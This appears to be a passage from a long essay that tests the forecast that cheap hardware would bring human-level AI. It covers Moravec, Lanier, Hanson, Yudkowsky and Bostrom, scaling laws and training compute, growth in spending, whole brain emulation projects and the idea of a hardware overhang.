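Fast hardware produces intelligence only if someone finds programs that can use it. Moravec gave the most detailed evidence that such programs would follow the hardware, based on AI's failures.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Computers became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but Moravec calculated that the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. In the 1960s, a machine that fast cost a few million dollars. As funding tightened and research groups multiplied, laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A machine running at about 1 MIPS cost $100,000 in the early 1980s (a VAX), $10,000 in the mid-1980s (a Sun-3 workstation) and $1,000 in 1990 (a basic personal computer). After that, researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper, and the speed available to them rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and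 500 MIPS by 1998.

Better programs soon appeared. At about 10 MIPS, programs could read most printed text, and at 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. A vision program that could only track a white line at 1 MIPS could follow a road at 100 MIPS. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken almost five years on a 1-MIPS machine.

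Moravec used chess as a comparison case. Companies such as IBM and Cray lent chess programmers their best machines, and chess programs improved throughout the period when the rest of AI was stuck. Their ratings rose from about 800 in 1956 to more than 2,700 in 1997. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine. That is about 23 doublings, so each doubling added at most about 80 rating points.

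But chess is an unusually favourable example. A chess program that searches one move deeper plays better even if nobody has learned anything new about chess, but a faster computer would not have enabled a translation program of 1970 to work out what a sentence meant. The improvements of the 1990s may also have had other causes, since digital text and statistical methods spread in the same years.

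Moravec's history also counts against the simplest version of the hardware argument. AI programs got no faster during the freeze, even though the price of 1 MIPS fell by a factor of several thousand. The important factor was how much computing people gave to a single program, which depends on budgets as well as prices.

### The case that software would not keep up

Lanier thought that software was getting worse as hardware improved. In his essay on Edge he described a "reverse Moore's Law", by which programs grow slower and more bloated until they use up whatever the hardware offers. Part of his explanation was that doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work, as when a program must compare every item with every other. He also complained that software was brittle, which means that one small mistake can stop a whole program. He concluded that Moore's law wasn't steep enough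 to overcome these problems without "unforeseen intellectual achievements".

Lanier conceded that speech recognition and translation had improved. Both fields were moving to programs that learn from examples. A trained neural network, for example, is a fairly short program plus a huge set of numbers, and small errors in the numbers usually change its output only slightly. Lanier's objection was sound for software that people write line by line, but most of the progress came from programs that learn.

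His mathematical point still applies. A standard transformer, the network design behind almost all language models, compares every word fragment with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the comparisons. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that in September 2026 the delay before GPT-5.6 began to answer grew with the square of the text's length, while for two Claude 5 models it grew almost in proportion to the length.

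Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a different objection in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he saw three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. He expected none of them to succeed by 2045. He thought scientific understanding of the brain would come slowly because each advance exposes more complexity, an effect he called the "complexity brake". Engineers have since made much progress on the third approach without understanding the brain in detail. They can describe how a language model learns but cannot explain in detail how it does most of what it does. Allen may still be right about 2045, but he was wrong that people must understand an ability before they can produce it in a machine.

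Hofstadter had underestimated raw speed before. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he guessed that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat the world champion but could only play chess. In 2023 Hofstadter told an interviewer that the progress of language models had shaken some of his core beliefs.

Sandberg wrote in *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of his work with Shulman, that hardware had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, but machine intelligence had made no comparable leap. Better software often gave bigger jumps than better hardware. He and Shulman suspected that AI depended on rare insights that must come one after another, so 10,000 people working for one year could not replace 1,000 people working for ten.

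Most of that billionfold increase never reached AI programs. By Moravec's account, the computing power available to them did not grow before 1990, and a fast desktop computer of 2010 ran at roughly 100,000 MIPS, which is 100,000 times what they had in those years. The choice of scale also hides part of the effect. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy showed that chess ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years while hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. If each doubling of computing power adds a fixed amount of skill, even an enormous increase in hardware looks disappointing.

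Hanson made the closest prediction, after a debate with Yudkowsky at the trading firm Jane Street. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) wrote that most AI successes come when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously", and that new designs contributed little. One of his examples was Watson, the IBM system that had just beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by combining many small techniques. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", and thought an old desktop might be enough. He wrote this in a 2013 essay, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reprinted with the debate.

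### An old method on new hardware

A little more than a year after the debate, AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Each program had five guesses per photograph. AlexNet got all five wrong on 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, had built it with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. It was a convolutional network, a design that Yann LeCun had used in 1989 to read handwritten digits.

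The main difference was the amount of computing. The Toronto group trained AlexNet on 1.2 million photographs in less than a week, using two graphics cards made for video games. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. At one operation per instruction, a 500-MIPS machine from 1998 would have needed 30 years, and the 1-MIPS machines of the freeze would have needed about 15,000 years.

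*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate, gives this point to Hanson, because running on graphics cards mattered more to AlexNet than any particular algorithm did. That seems right, but AlexNet also needed a large set of labelled photographs, which the internet made possible and which had existed only since 2009. Hanson was also wrong about where a machine's knowledge would come from. He had high hopes for Cyc, a project whose staff had been typing in facts by hand since 1984, whereas language models learn facts from ordinary text.

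The method was old enough that someone could have tried it on a supercomputer years earlier. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the essayist gwern explains why nobody did. On slow computers, neural networks lose to simpler programs that contain more of their programmers' knowledge, so they attract little funding. Making them work takes many failed experiments, which nobody would pay for on a supercomputer. Researchers found the right techniques only when an experiment cost almost nothing. This explanation was made after the fact and is hard to test, but it gives the software premise a plausible mechanism, since cheap hardware lets researchers afford the failed experiments.

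Bostrom doubted in 1998 that backpropagation would scale, and the design of neural networks at the time explains why. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect that error, then adjusts all the parameters slightly. In the networks of the time, the correction shrank on its way back. The S-shaped function in each unit had a slope of at most one quarter, so after ten layers the correction could shrink by a factor of 4^10, or about a million, and the early layers learned almost nothing.

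The remedies were simple. AlexNet used an activation function whose slope is one whenever a unit is active. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft added shortcuts that carry the correction past each group of layers, and trained a network 152 layers deep. Bostrom's doubt was reasonable, but it was wrong, since the largest language models still learn by backpropagation.

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan measured how far the same approach could go. They trained language models of many sizes and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word fragment. With model size and data chosen well, the loss fell smoothly as computation C increased:

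loss ∝ C^−0.05

Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Companies could use this measured relationship, which Moravec had lacked, to justify a much bigger machine before building it. It also helps to explain why Shulman and Sandberg found only a weak link. A billionfold increase in computation would cut the loss by only about 65%, if the law held over so wide a range. Small reductions in loss have still accompanied large gains in what models can do, and the law doesn't predict which abilities will appear at which loss.

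Developers then ran something close to the billionfold experiment on single models. The figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Date | Training computation (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 660,000 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 45 million |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 450 million |
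| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.1 billion |

AlexNet could name the main object in a photograph. The models at the bottom of the table write programs, translate between dozens of languages and answer graduate-level science questions. Data and methods changed too, so computation doesn't explain all of the improvement, but the contrast with the years after 1970 is clear.

Recent estimates are rough because companies seldom publish details. A separate Epoch AI list puts GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the figure above. In September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although companies could by then afford much larger ones. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, that many chips could perform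 about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, ten times the total for Grok 4.

### Cheaper chips or bigger budgets

According to the hardware argument, AI improves because computing gets cheaper. Training computation can also grow because developers spend more. Epoch AI has split the growth of the largest training runs since 2018 into three factors.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
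|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69 times | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 times | 33% |

The factors multiply, so the shares come from their logarithms. For the number of chips, the share is ln 1.69 ÷ (ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53) = 0.525 ÷ 1.294, or 41%. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The fastest chips cost much more than they used to, so computing power per dollar has grown more slowly than chip speed. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, after inflation. If that rate had applied for the 12.8 years from AlexNet to Grok 4, a dollar would have bought about 160 times as much computation by the end. Training computation actually grew by a factor of about 1.1 billion, so higher spending would have to account for the remaining factor of more than six million.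 On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation would then account for about a quarter of the growth since 2012, and higher spending, including the cost of longer runs, for three quarters.

Cheaper computation may account for even less than a quarter of the growth in computing power. AlexNet's graphics cards sold for about $500 each. An H100 costs roughly 60 times as much and is about 600 times as fast, partly because it uses shorter numbers. By that comparison, a dollar buys only ten times as much computation, and cheaper computation accounts for about a tenth of the growth. By Epoch AI's figures, computation has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 and cost by a factor of 3.5, so spending again accounts for more than three quarters of the growth.

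Without the extra money, progress would have been far slower. If developers had kept spending what AlexNet cost, in 2025 they could have bought 160 times its computation, or about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP. That is more than was used to train GPT-1, which struggled to write a coherent page, and less than was used to train BERT-Large. Both language models date from 2018.

Moravec thought nobody would spend $20 million, about $40 million in today's money, on one artificial human. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that one of the company's mid-sized models cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists costs of hundreds of millions of dollars for the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total computing bill, which covers research and serving customers as well as training, rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion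 in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Moravec's mistake about what a human-level mind would be worth is odd, because he gave the reason companies would pay for one in the same paper. He pointed out that animals learn one at a time, whereas a robot's training can be copied. He imagined big computers at the factory, perhaps supercomputers, that would learn from large sets of examples and pass the results to huge numbers of robots with modest processors. Companies now train and sell language models much as he described. A machine too expensive to justify for producing one worker can be well worth buying if it produces software that millions of people use at once.

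The premise that software follows cheap hardware therefore needs amending. Cheap graphics cards let two students show that an old method worked, and the demonstration attracted more money than any forecast based on price had allowed for. That spending, rather than falling prices, drove most of the growth after 2012.

Growth through spending also has limits that growth through falling prices doesn't. Epoch AI calculates that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer would do better to wait for newer hardware and methods. At recent rates, the longest runs will reach that length around 2027. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth, so developers will then need to add chips faster to maintain the pace.

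### Better algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older result. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation than it had in 2012. An Epoch AI team led by Anson Ho estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months.

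In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla model performed better on most tests than its earlier Gopher model, despite using slightly less computation (5.8 × 10^23 FLOP against 6.3 × 10^23). Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. The improvement came from knowing how to divide computation between model size and data.

Shulman and Sandberg were right that hardware alone isn't enough. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that it lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

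Hardware and algorithms are harder to separate than these measurements suggest. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Including other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with transformers, and the gain from that change grows with model size.

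Suppose that loss falls with computation C as C^−0.05 under an old design and C^−0.06 under a new one, with equal losses at C = 1. To match the new design at C, the old one needs C^1.2, which is C^0.2 times as much computation. That is 1.6 times as much after a tenfold increase in C and 16 times as much after a millionfold increase. These exponents are only illustrative, but they show how a design that seems barely worth adopting on a small computer can save a lot of computation on a large one.

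If this is right, much of the software progress that looks independent of hardware depended on hardware growth. A researcher who had invented the transformer in 1998 might have tested it, found little benefit and moved on. Companies also devote a lot of computation to finding out which training methods work best, according to Josh You, an Epoch AI researcher quoted in the Transformer article. Insight was as necessary as Shulman and Sandberg thought, but researchers often needed large computers to recognise it.

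The link between computing power and intelligence is weaker for running models than for training them. Epoch AI reports that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Chips have improved far more slowly, so most of the fall must have other causes, including smaller models, better software and price competition. Smaller models have improved partly because developers train them on the outputs of larger ones, so these gains also depend to some extent on scale.

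The full premise has not yet been tested. Shulman and Sandberg's version allows two decades between the arrival of the hardware and that of the software. Home computers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing speed between 2020 and 2025, so the deadline falls in the early to mid-2040s.

### The order in which abilities arrived

Moravec also predicted which abilities computers would acquire first. He pictured human skills as a landscape and growing computing power as a flood. Arithmetic and rote memory lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. People find the skills on the peaks easy because these were needed for survival and evolved over a long time. Calculation is hard for people, so a modest machine can beat them at it. In 1998 he thought the water had reached the foothills and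 would cover the peaks within another half century.

| Ability | Moravec's placing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Lowland | Machines far ahead of people by the 1950s |
| Chess | Foothill | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Theorem proving | Foothill | EQP's single success in 1996; olympiad gold-medal scores in 2025; the Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, in November 2026 |
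| Locomotion | Peak | Four-legged robots that climb stairs on sale by 2020 |
| Social interaction | Peak | Fluent conversation by 2022; passed as human in short text chats in 2025 |
| Hand-eye coordination | Peak | Narrow tasks only by 2026 |

The largest error concerns theorem proving. EQP searched through the consequences of a few axioms, much as Deep Blue searched through moves, and could not have followed an ordinary mathematics lecture. Machines became good at mathematics in general only after they had learned to hold a conversation, and largely because of it, since the systems that succeeded were language models. Machines managed social interaction, at least in writing, much earlier than its place on a peak implied. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, and they picked GPT-4.5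 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a character.

Moravec could fairly reply that typing is a small part of social life, which also includes reading faces, timing jokes and keeping up friendships for years. But his abstract measure, the computing power that evolution had devoted to a skill, would not have led anyone to expect machines to learn conversation before mathematics.

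The supply of training material explains the order better. The internet holds trillions of words of people explaining, arguing and joking, all free to copy. Chess programs can generate their own examples by playing themselves. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can check proofs, so a model can practise on problems without a person marking its answers. Nothing similar exists for hand movements. OpenVLA, a robot-control model of June 2024, learned from about 970,000 recorded demonstrations. Llama 3.1, which Meta released the next month, is a language model that learned from 15 trillion word fragments. By Epoch AI's estimates, it also used about 350 times as much training computation as OpenVLA.

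Skilled movement doesn't need much computing when practice is easy. In 2023 the Swift system won drone races against three human champions. It had learned mostly in simulation, where crashes do no damage, and its training took 5.3 × 10^16 FLOP, about a ninth of what AlexNet's training took. A drone's flight is fairly easy to simulate, but how a shirt folds or a jar lid sticks is much harder, and a robot that practices in the real world learns slowly and breaks things.

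Moravec was right that dexterity would come late. In 2026 humanoid robots are doing trial work on factory lines, but none can clean up an unfamiliar kitchen as an ordinary adult would. In 1998 he predicted that machines would match the hardest human skills within half a century, so that prediction remains open until 2048. He was only partly right about the order in which machines would acquire skills, because he assumed that computing power alone decides it and left out how easily machines can get examples and practice for each skill.

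## Copying the brain to get the software

The hardware argument can avoid the software premise by relying on the human brain, which already runs software that works. Anyone who could copy that software would need only a fast enough computer, even if nobody understood intelligence. Forecasters had two versions of this idea before 2012. One was to discover the brain's general learning principles and build a machine that learns as a child does. The other was whole brain emulation, copying a particular brain in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original.

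### Borrowing the brain's learning rules

In 1998 Bostrom argued that a brain-like machine needs the right learning rules, a suitable initial structure and plenty of sensory input, as well as fast hardware. Cameras and microphones could supply the input. He suspected that the brain uses very few learning rules, perhaps two or three. One candidate was Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two neurons that are active together.

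The brain's initial structure was a bigger worry. If evolution had built a separate, intricate circuit for each mental ability, engineers would have to work out every one. Bostrom cited evidence against such specialization. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. In people blind since early childhood, the visual cortex can help process the feel of Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and species. He concluded that neuroscientists might not have much left to discover, and his "wild guess" was that they would know enough by 2012.

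AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, but it learned by backpropagation, which Bostrom had called biologically unrealistic. Neuroscientists still don't agree on how the brain adjusts its synapses to learn a complicated skill, so Bostrom's date was right only by luck. His argument about structure has held up better, since a single general design, the transformer, now learns to handle text, images and sound with little built-in structure for any of them.

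People disagree about how much deep learning drew on neuroscience, but its basic idea, a network of simple units that learns by changing its connections, came from the brain. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled their artificial units on neurons in 1943, and Donald Hebb proposed his learning rule in 1949. Convolutional networks descend from a 1980 design by Kunihiko Fukushima, who drew on the discovery that cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges in small patches of the scene. Demis Hassabis, the neuroscientist who co-founded DeepMind, has argued that AI researchers continued to use ideas from neuroscience, citing DeepMind's game-playing programs, which relearn from stored experience much as the hippocampus replays recent events.

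Sceptics can answer that nearly all of this brain science was decades old when neural networks began to work well. Backpropagation is an application of calculus, and engineers produced the graphics cards, large datasets and transformers. This answer matters more for the hardware argument, which depends on whether AI had to wait for new discoveries about the brain, and it did not. Bostrom's forecast was wrong about the mechanism, but the error supports the hardware argument, because AI had mostly lacked computing power and data.

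Moravec never expected much from neuroscience. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, a mid-1990s essay, he called the direct imitation of nervous systems "very slow", partly because examining a working brain is tedious.

### Porting a mind

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared copying a brain to porting software, or moving it to a new kind of computer. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it works if she understands the language it is written in. The brain's equivalent of that language is the behaviour of small units such as synapses or cells, so scientists would need a good model of how each unit responds to its inputs. They could then take a brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run the model on a computer. The result, an "upload", should act like the original person even if nobody could explain why.

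Hanson thought uploads might well arrive before AI. After nine years of AI research, he had the impression that designing intelligence from scratch was one of the hardest tasks people faced, so brain-scale computers could exist long before anyone could write a mind for them. Uploads would then transform the economy, because anyone could copy a trained worker. If even one capable contract lawyer agreed to unlimited copying, wages for contract lawyers would fall to about the lowest she would accept, while total wealth rose. He argued against delaying uploads, because computers would keep getting cheaper and the change would then be more sudden.

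He also expected janitors' jobs to be safe for longer than programmers', because early uploads would lack good bodies. Language models lack bodies too, and so far they have affected programmers' jobs before janitors'.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned the idea into an engineering plan after a workshop in Oxford. Technicians would preserve a brain chemically, slice it and scan it. Software would convert the images into a model of the neurons and their connections, and a large computer would run the model.

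Brain emulation depends on the brain having scale separation, which means that details below some level stop mattering. Computers have this property, so engineers can emulate an old machine by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its circuits. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies keep affecting large ones. If the brain resembles the fluid, emulation may be infeasible.

Sandberg and Bostrom used a scale of eleven levels of detail, and most workshop participants expected emulation to need a level between 4 and 6. The table gives the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time and the earliest year when someone could afford it. They gave no estimates for the two coarsest levels or for the finest, which includes quantum effects.

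| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP per second | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
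| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | Location of protein complexes in the cell | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

Level 5 shows how they got these figures. The model divides the brain's neurons into short segments called compartments:

10^15 compartments × 1,000 FLOP per step × 10,000 steps per second = 10^22 FLOP per second

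To estimate the dates, they assumed that computing power per dollar would grow tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and about every 6.4 years for ordinary machines.

The table contains two errors. The inputs for level 4 are 10^15 connections, 10 FLOP per step and 1,000 steps per second, which multiply to 10^19, not 10^18. Sandberg and Bostrom also labelled both sets of dates as the earliest year for $1 million, but the supercomputer dates fit a budget of about $100 million. That is what they thought Roadrunner, the machine behind the 2008 entry, had cost. For $1 million, their formula gives about 2026 for level 4 and 2041 for level 5.

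*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) projected that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5, which models the electrophysiology of neurons, is detailed enough. After the correction, that date still holds, but only when projected from the supercomputer trend. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) repeats the mid-century date without the level 5 condition.

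The forecast for processing speed was fairly good. By 2020, $100 million bought about 10^18 FLOP per second in AI chips at 16-bit precision. Frontier, which cost about $600 million, became the first supercomputer to reach that speed at 64 bits on Linpack in 2022. The memory forecast was much too optimistic. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that by 2019, $1 million would buy the 8,000 terabytes needed for level 4. Memory cost roughly $4 a gigabyte that year, so 8,000 terabytes cost about $32 million.

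### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

IBM and the Swiss university EPFL launched the Blue Brain project in May 2005. In a postscript that October, Bostrom reported that the project aimed to build an accurate software replica of a cortical column within two to three years. A column is a small cylinder of cortex, in this case with 10,000 neurons. He wrote that success would provide hard evidence of an upper limit on the computing power that human intelligence needs.

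Blue Brain eventually far exceeded the promised size. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 version with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, modelled on rat cortex. But the researchers had no wiring diagram to copy, so their software placed cells according to measured densities, connected them where their branches came close together, and then removed connections until the totals matched experiments. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such a model is realistic only in a statistical sense.

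The model reproduced some activity recorded in living animals. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because many different settings of the neurons and synapses can produce similar activity. The model also couldn't provide the upper limit Bostrom hoped for on the computing power needed for intelligence, because the simulated patch of cortex performed no recognisably intelligent task.

Henry Markram, who led Blue Brain, said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Union backed his larger Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its direction, and its managers shifted the emphasis to shared tools and data. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It had produced brain atlases and computing services for researchers, but no simulated human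 brain.

### What wiring diagrams can and cannot do

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome, or complete wiring diagram, of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simulation with very simple model neurons, which add up their inputs and fire when the total reaches a threshold. In tests on feeding and grooming, 91% of the simulation's 164 predictions were correct.

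This is the best evidence so far for scale separation, because crude model neurons with accurate wiring were enough to predict parts of an animal's behaviour. But feeding and grooming depend on fairly direct circuits from the senses to the muscles. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as of 2025 nobody had simulated a fly brain with all its neurons active at their normal background levels.

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the animal's brain. The mapped tissue contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The researchers had first recorded about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse, so they can compare the wiring with the cells' activity. Software traced most of the map, and by January 2025 people had corrected its tracing of just over 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry neurons' signals.

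The most informative case is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. Biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation, though they noted that detailed electrical measurements of the worm's neurons were missing. A volunteer project called OpenWorm began in 2011. Its simulated worm can crawl but can't yet learn or steer by smell and temperature as a real worm does. A newer model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag movement and some simple responses to its surroundings.

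The wiring diagram's omissions hold this work back, not computing power, since a laptop can simulate 300 simple neurons. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they are not connected to.

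### What limits emulation now

Scanning is slow and expensive, though it is improving fast. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the best electron microscopes, running continuously, would take about four years to image a mouse brain in enough detail to trace its wiring. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large, so imaging one in the same time would take 48,000 microscopes. Tracing and checking the neurons adds to the cost. The total cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain more than $8 trillion, and mammals' larger neurons are harder to trace.

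Measuring how neurons behave may be harder still, because it requires a living brain. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once while resolving individual signals. The record in mice is about a million of roughly 70 million neurons, imaged twice a second, but some neurons fire dozens of times a second. Light scatters too much in brain tissue to show single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres down. Researchers hope to infer behaviour from structure instead. Nobody knows how much they can infer this way, but one study of mouse cortex found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength.

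Even a finished copy would be hard to check, because the field has no agreed test. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer convincingly, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention. A true emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. Testing an emulation therefore requires new situations and deliberate disturbances, such as silencing the same neurons in the animal and in the model.

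Hardware does matter for simulating larger brains, but mostly because of memory and the speed of moving data between chips. A simple real-time simulation of a mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOP per second, which a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip can supply. It also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and that chip has only 288 gigabytes. Research groups have already run simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters, but they lacked the data to make those networks resemble any actual person's brain.

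### Possible, but neither first nor paced by hardware

No one has yet tested the claim that a human brain can be emulated. Sandberg and Bostrom said at the time that it depends mainly on scale separation, and the fly results are mildly encouraging. The worm results suggest that a copy will need to include chemical signals as well as wiring, which makes emulation harder but doesn't rule it out.

The claim that hardware would set the pace of brain emulation has so far been wrong about what limits progress. Sandberg and Bostrom named computing power and funding for scanning facilities as the two likeliest limits on large simulations. They were right about scanning. But if computing power had been the main obstacle, the worm would have been emulated well before larger animals, and it still lacks a faithful emulation. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg called emulation a "hardware-dominated"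 route but also warned that it might get stuck on the neuroscience, which has proved closer to the truth.

Emulation is also very unlikely to come first. Neither technology has met the strict standard of substituting for people in almost every field, but AI does a great deal of paid work and emulation does none. Hanson's reasoning failed because he assumed that people must either copy a mind or understand intelligence well enough to write one. Training a neural network requires neither, because the training process produces the program.

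Money widened the gap between AI and brain emulation, because a language model can earn revenue once it does half a job well, whereas a half-finished emulation earns nothing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. The main American programme for mapping brain connections, launched in 2023, had a budget of $150 million over five years, and Anthropic spent about sixty times as much on computing in a single quarter of 2026. If emulation arrives, AI will probably have helped to build it, since AI software that traces neurons is already a main reason these maps have become so much cheaper.

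## Hardware overhang

Under the hardware argument, the programs that would make computers intelligent could arrive two or three decades after cheap brain-scale computers. If hardware keeps improving in the meantime, a great deal of computing power will already be available when the programs arrive. Forecasters call this a hardware overhang, but they have used the term for three different things.

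An *old-machine overhang* exists if computers built years ago could run a human-level mind and only the program is missing. A *surplus overhang* exists if, when someone works out how to build such a mind, the world has far more hardware than one needs. A *training overhang* exists if making a mind takes much more computing power than running it, so its makers can then run many copies on the same machines. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term in the surplus sense and includes hardware that its owners could divert from other work.

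### Whether old computers were enough

In *Re: Singularity*, an email to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that existing computers were powerful enough for superhuman AI. With as much computing power as a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he thought he could build an intelligence with superhuman scientific ability within five years. With much less computing power, it might take ten years, but "a substantial fraction of the current Internet" would be enough. He concluded that humanity had "passed the point of no return in 1996".

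The hardware he asked for was more realistic than it sounds. The Internet linked about 37 million computers in mid-1998. At 100 MIPS each, they could have performed about 1.2 × 10^24 operations in ten years, roughly four times what OpenAI later used to train GPT-3. But their connections were too slow for them to train a large network together. A home modem carried 56,000 bits a second, so sending one round of corrections for a network with a billion parameters would have taken more than three days, and training takes many thousands of rounds.

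AI companies now have budgets that match the Manhattan Project's, which was about $2 billion in the 1940s, or some $35 billion in today's money. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic alone spends close to $40 billion a year on computing. Using this money and far more computing power than the whole Internet had in 1998, companies have built systems that outdo most people at mathematics but still fail at ordinary office tasks.

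Yudkowsky went further in a December 2008 comment reprinted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. He made a rough guess, with no calculation behind it, that a mind about as formidable as a human one could run on a desktop computer of the day, or perhaps on one from 1996, and on something smaller still if a superintelligence did the designing.

Yudkowsky (2008) gave part of his reasoning in *Hard takeoff*, a blog post from the same day. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain must do many things in parallel that a faster machine could do one after another. He suspected that most of this parallelism was a way to compensate for slow neurons, much like looking up stored answers. One reader objected that the brain's parallelism does useful computation, as a graphics chip's does. Later history supports the reader's objection, since neural networks became useful only on chips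 that do thousands of multiplications at once.

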